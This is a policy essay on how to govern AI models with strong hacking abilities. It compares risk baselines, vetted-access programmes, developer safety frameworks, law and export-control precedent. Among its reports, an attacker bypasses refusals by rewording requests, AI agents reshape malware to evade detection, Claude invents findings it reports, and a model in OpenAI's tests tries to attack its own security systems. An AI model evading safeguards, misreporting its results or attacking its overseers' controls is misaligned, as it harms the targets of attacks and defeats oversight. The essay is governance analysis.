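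Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source software, and its own programming went mainly into connecting them to Claude. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. In the formula, the clearest gain was in the number of attempts, since a few people could attack many targets at once. The effect on the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without AI.

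*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that 69% of the 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (getting from one hacked machine to others on the same network), and those accounts had the highest average risk scores. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

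Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe all misuse of Claude. Their data cast doubt on neat divisions between novices and experts. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score, which were meant to measure how much AI could help and how much damage might follow.

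Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, contains cases from all three kinds of attacker:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the software no longer did.
- Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, ran an automated search for flaws in network and security products. One part of it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
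- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside.
- A lone French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw to take over at least four websites, and separately stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an OALABS Research report on a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He was careless, and edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. His prompts were vague, and Claude filled in the missing details. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

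### What the choice of models implies

The attackers in Anthropic's September report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the Mythos models. The Ethiopian hacker also used public models. So a good deal of serious crime and espionage was possible without a restricted model, which supports part of premise 1.

Fable's absence from the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Fable 5 was on sale for only a little over two of the nine months, and Mythos was open only to vetted organisations. Attackers may have tried Fable and failed, avoided it because of its safeguards, or used it without Anthropic noticing. If the safeguards work, one would expect no cases even if the model were very dangerous.

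One case suggests that attackers did not think the public models were good enough. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes and failed. He may have overestimated how much the model would help him, but he evidently wanted something more capable than Opus.

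Attackers also went to some trouble to use Claude when they could have downloaded an open-weight model. Several stole access keys from Anthropic's customers, which gave them free computing power and made their traffic look like the customer's. This may mean open models were worse for their purposes. It may also just reflect Anthropic's limited view, since the company can see how people use Claude but not how they use a copy of GLM on their own machines.

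Many of the attacks did not depend on new flaws. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually got in with stolen credentials, and a model that is very good at finding zero-days adds little for someone who already has a password. Anthropic argues that the risk from AI is greater across the whole course of an attack than in exploit development alone. If so, a lead on ExploitGym overstates how much a restricted model would help an ordinary criminal. The model could still be a great help to a group like the Chinese-speaking one, which was already using public models to look for zero-days.

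### The value of a head start

Restricting a model seldom keeps an ability from attackers permanently, but it can delay them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it in practice. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes a similar argument about a "defenders' window". OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it benefits if they hurry, but its argument may still be right.

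How much a delay helps defenders depends on whether they can install a fix before attackers can build an exploit. Suppose a restricted model finds the print shop's caption bug on day 0. The maintainers publish a fix on day 30, and every shop has installed it by day 90. An attacker with the same model needs 10 days to find the flaw and build an exploit.

| Situation | Attackers can strike from | Shops exposed for |
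|---|---|---|
| Attackers get the model on day 0 | Day 10 | 80 days |
| Attackers get an equal model on day 150 | Day 160 | 0 days |
| Same delay, but attackers use a public model to work backwards from the fix in 10 days | Day 40 | 50 days |

The third row is the most realistic, because publishing a fix reveals the flaw. In that case, a five-month delay saves the shops only 30 days of exposure. If the public model needed 60 days to turn the fix into an exploit, the shops would all be safe by the time it finished. The head start matters most when public models are clearly worse at building exploits from known flaws, as they were when Mythos Preview came out.

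Slow repairs also reduce the value of the delay. A factory that can install the fix only during a shutdown on day 300 would be exposed for 290 days if attackers had the model from the start. If they got an equal model on day 150 and ignored the published fix, it would still be exposed for 140 days. The delay helps only if defenders have the restricted model, or something as good, during that time. Between 12 and 26 June 2026, Anthropic's vetted partners could not use Mythos 5 either, so those two weeks gave them no head start from that model.

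Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" because open-weight models are improving quickly, their guardrails are easy to remove, and "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore". He thinks governments should therefore prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Uren's evidence is strongest for ordinary crime. The hacker in Addis Ababa needed little skill and no restricted model. Uren says the same man could now get equal results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the attacks. Uren also concedes that an independent evaluation found the open-weight Kimi 2.5 worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws, which are the abilities people wanted to restrict.

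Events soon partly supported Uren's argument. By September, GLM-5.3 could build Chrome exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. But a delay of about five months still has value. In the invented example, the arrival of an equal open-weight model after five months cuts what the restricted model adds over the year from $4 million to $1.7 million. Restricting each new generation for its first five months could prevent harm every time. Uren's argument is a good reason to spend those months repairing systems.

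### The drifting baseline

Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose companies release five models in a row, and each lets attackers do 10% more harm than the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its own increase small. But 1.1⁵ is about 1.61, so after the fifth release attackers can do 61% more harm than they could before the first.

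*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* is especially critical of open-weight developers who justify a release by comparing it with their own previous one, because nobody can take either model back.

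Developers' policies allow for this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that companies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model to a world without modern AI or to the riskiest models already on the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives lower scores to policies that let a company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

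GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that standards can also collapse suddenly if one company weakens its protections and several others follow at once. A company that matches a careless rival leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, grow with the number of users. In cybersecurity, criminals could use a second unprotected model if they had no account with the first or if the first developer had banned them.

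Developers can also cite each other's models as the baseline, as they can when scoring jailbreaks. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risks. One participant in the discussion argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another doubted this and proposed a case with three developers and a probability of 80% each. If 80% is each developer's independent chance of causing the same disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is then 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total.

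This is a serious objection to using marginal risk as an excuse, but it doesn't make the calculation wrong. A company deciding about one model, with no influence over its rivals, needs to know what that decision will change. A government that can set rules for all three developers should compare the world with all three models to the world with none.

The most common remedy is a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' work, measures added risk against a world without language models. GovAI lists another option, which is to compare against the world at an earlier date, for example with the models available in 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the fifth release in the example shows an increase of 61% instead of 10%.

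Someone judging a release needs to compare the model against both a current baseline and a fixed one. The current baseline shows how much harm withdrawing the model would prevent, because attackers will not go back to the tools of 2023 if a government withdraws one model in 2026. The fixed baseline shows how far total harm has risen.

The estimate also depends on whose models are in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether a company's own earlier models belong there. If they do, a company can make each new model look safer by having released the previous one. In June, five of the eight models that Anthropic used for comparison were its own. Anthropic's claim about the Amazon results still holds without them, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 also passed its tests. A government that can also withdraw other companies' closed models might exclude GPT-5.5 too,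 which would leave only Kimi.

The *International AI Safety Report* suggests setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before making marginal comparisons. If the limit in the example were 30% above the fixed baseline, the first two releases would bring the total to 21%, and the third would exceed the limit at 33%. The third developer might reasonably complain, because its release would add no larger a percentage than either of the first two. But better defences could keep the total within the limit, because the limit applies to the harm that attackers can still do after defenders have adapted.

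## Choosing between release, vetted access and withdrawal

Someone who has estimated a model's added harm must then choose among four main options. The developer can publish the parameters (open release), offer the model to everyone with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or limit the full abilities to approved users (vetted access), as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The fourth option, withdrawal, takes the model away from everyone, including approved users.

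Developers often combine these, as Anthropic did in June and OpenAI did later with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. OpenAI gives both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", yet anyone can use Astra. A capability rating therefore doesn't determine which option is right. The other findings have to do that:

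| Option | Results that favour it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | An open-weight model already does equally well on the same tasks, including exploit building | The model has a clear lead at any stage where attackers are short of skill |
| Release with safeguards | The model has a large lead, but testers can't get at it | A bypass finds flaws that public models miss |
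| Vetted access | The lead is large, defenders need it, and they can install fixes before attackers catch up | Few defenders get in, or an equal open-weight model is weeks away |
| Withdrawal | Attackers can reach the restricted abilities now and the developer can't quickly stop them | Public substitutes are as good, or defenders are using the model for urgent repairs |

The options also differ in how easily the developer can correct a mistake. If a safeguarded release turns out to be too permissive, the developer can tighten the classifiers or switch the model off. It can do neither after an open release, so open release needs the strongest evidence. A mistaken withdrawal is easy to reverse, but defenders will have gone weeks without the model.

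In June, the results of Amazon's test favoured leaving Fable 5 on sale with a better classifier. It was not yet known whether the same technique could find hard flaws, so a short withdrawal of Fable 5 while testers found out would have been defensible. Withdrawing Mythos 5 on these grounds is harder to defend, because its users already had permission to do what the bypass might have allowed.

### The baselines in OpenAI's framework

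Each of these results depends on what the restricted model is compared with, and developers' own rules use several different comparisons. The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of "Critical" in September.

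A model meets that definition if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on what other models can do, so OpenAI would have to rate its model Critical even if rival models could do the same.

Other parts of the framework also use comparisons, each with a different baseline. When OpenAI decides which kinds of risk to track, it asks whether someone could already cause the harm with existing tools that don't involve frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. When it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, its advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold.

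The third comparison is in the clause on rivals, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened. It must then judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

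Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared, quoting OpenAI's sentence that it "may adjust our requirements". The clause is narrower than the quotation suggests, because the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement lists the conditions. But the condition about staying more protective is easy to meet if the rival's model is open-weight. Users can train the refusals out of GLM-5.3, for example, and almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective than one users can remove. In that case, the main limit on OpenAI is its own judgement of overall risk.

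OpenAI doesn't cite the clause in its September posts about Astra. It says it strengthened Astra's safeguards, but how it decided they were strong enough is more interesting. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

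According to the September post, the safeguards must stop malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and must catch the model if it takes harmful actions on its own. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other layers of protection for when the model doesn't refuse. But it doesn't give a minimum acceptable refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

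### The baselines in other policies and in law

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause on rivals. If a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The company rewrote the policy in 2026. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's proposed severity scale uses a more generous baseline, which includes "other, weaker AI models". Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

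California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion therefore doesn't appear to apply when the only other source is another general-purpose AI model.

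Amazon's results show the difference this makes. Public catalogues already described some of the flaws that Fable 5 found, so that information might qualify for the exclusion. The flaws that Amazon's researchers planted in new code were in no catalogue, and Kimi K2.7's ability to find them too would not help Anthropic. The example only illustrates the baseline, because nothing in the Amazon report comes near the law's threshold for harm. For cyberattacks, the law also concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight.

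OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, is less clear. Its lowest cyber tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources". OpenAI gives publicly documented exploits as an example but doesn't say whether a rival's chatbot or a downloadable model counts. The framework also uses SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, whereas "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would therefore be catastrophic under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

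The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets a developer do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. There must be no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know enough about how that model works. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences.

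These conditions would make premise 1 hard to use. Anthropic knows Opus 4.8 well but probably doesn't know enough about GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 would not help much as a reference either, because the model underlying Fable 5 is far better at multi-stage attacks. The conditions would also prevent a developer from choosing a carelessly protected rival as its reference, which removes one incentive to copy the weakest safeguards on the market.

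In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in 2025 on managing the misuse of such models. In it, NIST asks developers to consider what a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The guidance is voluntary and leaves open which AI models count as existing tools.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

An invented case shows how much depends on these definitions. As in the earlier example, criminal groups attempt 2,000 break-ins a year, each success costs the victim $200,000, and 6% of attempts would succeed with the restricted model. A regulator bars any model that would add more than $3 million in harm a year.

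| Baseline | Success rate without the restricted model | Added harm a year | What defenders save a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021, without AI | 3% | $12 million | $8 million |
| Today's tools and open-weight models | 5% | $4 million | $3 million |
| All public models, including closed ones | 5.5% | $2 million | $1 million |

The model is over the limit on the first two baselines and under it on the third, even though the model and the attackers are the same in all three. Using the first baseline resembles the test OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track, and using the third resembles Anthropic's jailbreak scale. The second baseline is the right one for a government that could also restrict the closed rivals.

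The last column matters if the regulator weighs harm against benefit. Defenders' savings also shrink as the substitutes improve, so harm and benefit need the same baseline. Someone who measures harm against all public models ($2 million) and benefits against the tools of 2021 ($8 million) will conclude that the model saves $6 million a year. If both are measured against all public models, the result is a net loss of $1 million a year. In its June reply, Anthropic measures the risk of Fable 5 against other models but describes the benefit as everything defenders do with such abilities, which encourages this mistake.

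A developer can publish its estimate of the model's cyber risk against more than one baseline, each counting a different set of substitutes. If the verdict is the same on all of them, the choice of baseline doesn't matter. If it changes, readers at least know that the disagreement is about which substitutes to count.

### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, but after the June order it had to work out access to Mythos 5 with the US government. At the end of June, they were still discussing access for US and foreign partners that were not on the first approved list. A company outside the United States that maintains important software could therefore need approval from both Anthropic and the US government.

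Applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak programme can apply as individuals or organisations. OpenAI divides it into two tiers:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer screening | Models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Intended work | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, attacking one's own organisation to test it |
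| Who should apply | Most defenders | Teams whose authorised work needs more than Blue allows |

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires them to make legal declarations about their work and monitors what they do. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a device that makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. This is a sensible precaution because attackers have stolen access keys from Anthropic's customers.

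The rules for GPT-6 Cyber are stricter. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI first gave it to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. International Business Times Australia reports that, by default, software requests to the model must come from approved networks, and that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do. Early users include Mozilla, Cisco and the security company Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that have little money.

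Some organisations can benefit from a restricted model without being approved to use it. OpenAI lets approved security companies use its restricted models on behalf of their customers, but the customers don't get the models. A small hospital could hire such a company to test its systems. The arrangement limits how many people have direct access, though it helps only those who can pay. Google competes for the same security customers but has so far offered only a limited pilot.

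Entry to the lower tier can be easy. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics start-up and has a hobbyist's interest in security. Justicz says he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He then pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had found a flaw years earlier and asked it to find bugs at least as serious. Two hours later he had a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it.

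A strict employment check might have kept Justicz out and left the flaw in place. But a criminal with a convincing stolen licence might get in the same way Justicz did. An identity check shows who someone is, or claims to be, and makes honest people easier to hold responsible, but it reveals little about what they intend to do with the model. Hand-picked lists also have weaknesses, as officials' suspicions about one Glasswing partner showed.

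Vetting the user also doesn't make the model safe. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when they were struggling with a hard exploit task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. An honest Daybreak Blue user could therefore set off an attack on someone else's computer. OpenAI advises users to run such work in isolated environments away from the open internet. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio similarly argued to Infosecurity Magazine that the controls that matter are in the user's own systems.

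Newer models seem to exceed their permitted limits less often. According to International Business Times Australia, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of test runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If its work resembled the tests, a company that starts 10,000 runs a year would have about 7 incidents instead of about 551.

### What defenders object to

Defenders complain that vetting, like other restrictions, binds only people who obey the rules. Fernholz reports that OpenAI counts only "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. Justicz, who is in the program, thinks OpenAI recently made Blue worse at finding flaws, though that is one user's impression. Finding several exploits also cost him about $5,000 in subscriptions and usage, more than many volunteer maintainers could afford.

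In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) uses this complaint to argue against vetting. Saxe argues that closed models with strong cyber abilities should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. In Saxe's view, defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before they release it, while skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation and so gain less from a better model than defenders do. Saxe also expects criminals to mostly avoid closed models, where the developer can watch them and block their accounts.

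The last step doesn't fit the evidence well, since the attackers in Anthropic's September report went to some trouble to use Claude. The argument about skilled attackers is stronger, though it leaves out people who have some skill but lack working exploits. A model that builds exploits could make the most difference to them.

Saxe's argument about numbers is stronger. A flaw that only vetted researchers could find stays open if none of them examines the program. Glasswing and Daybreak Red concentrate on large companies and widely used software, but many attacks go through neglected programs that no large company maintains. Wider access to a monitored model would help protect those programs. Keeping exploit building for the stricter tier, as OpenAI does, would reduce the risk and still allow most of this work, because finding and repairing a flaw rarely requires a complete attack.

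### The precedent of export controls on "intrusion software"

Governments have tried to restrict hacking tools before. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", partly to keep spying tools away from repressive governments. They defined the term as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then take or alter data, or make a program follow outside instructions.

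An exploit does this regardless of who writes it. The new controls applied to the tools and technical knowledge used to create and run intrusion software. A researcher who explained a new exploit to the foreign company whose product it attacked could therefore be exporting controlled technology. In the print shop example, a researcher might have needed a licence before telling the photo program's maintainers in another country how an attacker could take over their server.

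Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text. She writes on the Luta Security blog that it was so broad that it inadvertently covered reporting flaws, responding to attacks and working together on defence, "threatening catastrophic delays for defenders". By the end of 2017 the members had agreed exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. Her account is good evidence of what the controls covered, since she helped to change them, but it doesn't measure how many repairs they delayed.

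She sees the order against Fable 5 as the same mistake, and in some ways she is right. In both cases officials restricted a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Both restrictions applied to foreigners, although security teams routinely work across borders. The Wassenaar exemptions came four years after the controls. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double about ten times in four years, so a badly written rule for AI models could be obsolete long before anyone corrected it.

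The analogy also fails in other ways. Anyone who has a copy of an exploit can pass it on, and no government can recall it. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers, so the order stopped all use within hours. Moussouris writes that such restrictions do "nothing to impede attackers", which is too strong a claim for a closed model with a lead over public ones. In June the public models were still worse than Mythos at building exploits, and an attacker who had found a way to Fable 5's full abilities would have lost an advantage. She was more accurate in predicting that foreign and open-weight models would catch up within months, as GLM-5.3 did with Mythos Preview on Chrome exploits.

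The exemptions are also hard to reproduce in safeguards. A law can exempt incident response because a person can explain the purpose of an export and face a penalty for lying. A classifier can't take the explanation or the penalty into account, as the responders at Hugging Face found. Vetted access is the nearest equivalent of the Wassenaar exemptions, because the developer checks the person and the purpose before the work begins. It can help a victim in the middle of an attack only if approval is already in place or takes minutes.

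### The American testing framework

The White House had chosen a much milder approach ten days before the order against Fable 5. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The order also provided for a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part in it.

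*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is still licensing in practice. One reason is the order against Anthropic, and another is that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen both events will hesitate to release a model over officials' objections, regardless of the executive order's wording on licences.

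The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers. But two cases don't prove that officials now decide every release, and OpenAI says it used its own framework to decide to release Astra. Where officials do decide, developers lack what a licensing law would normally give them, such as a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the government's framework, so outsiders can't check which baseline, if any, government testers use.

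Anthropic wants formal regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. It has an obvious interest in this after June, but OpenAI's autumn release shows why the request is reasonable. In June, an official justified singling out Anthropic by saying that no other company's models surpassed the bar set by Mythos. By September, Astra had outperformed Mythos 5 on ExploitGym and on Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's public release with safeguards. Officials may have trusted those safeguards more than Fable 5's, or they may have moved the bar, and a developer planning its next release would need to know which.
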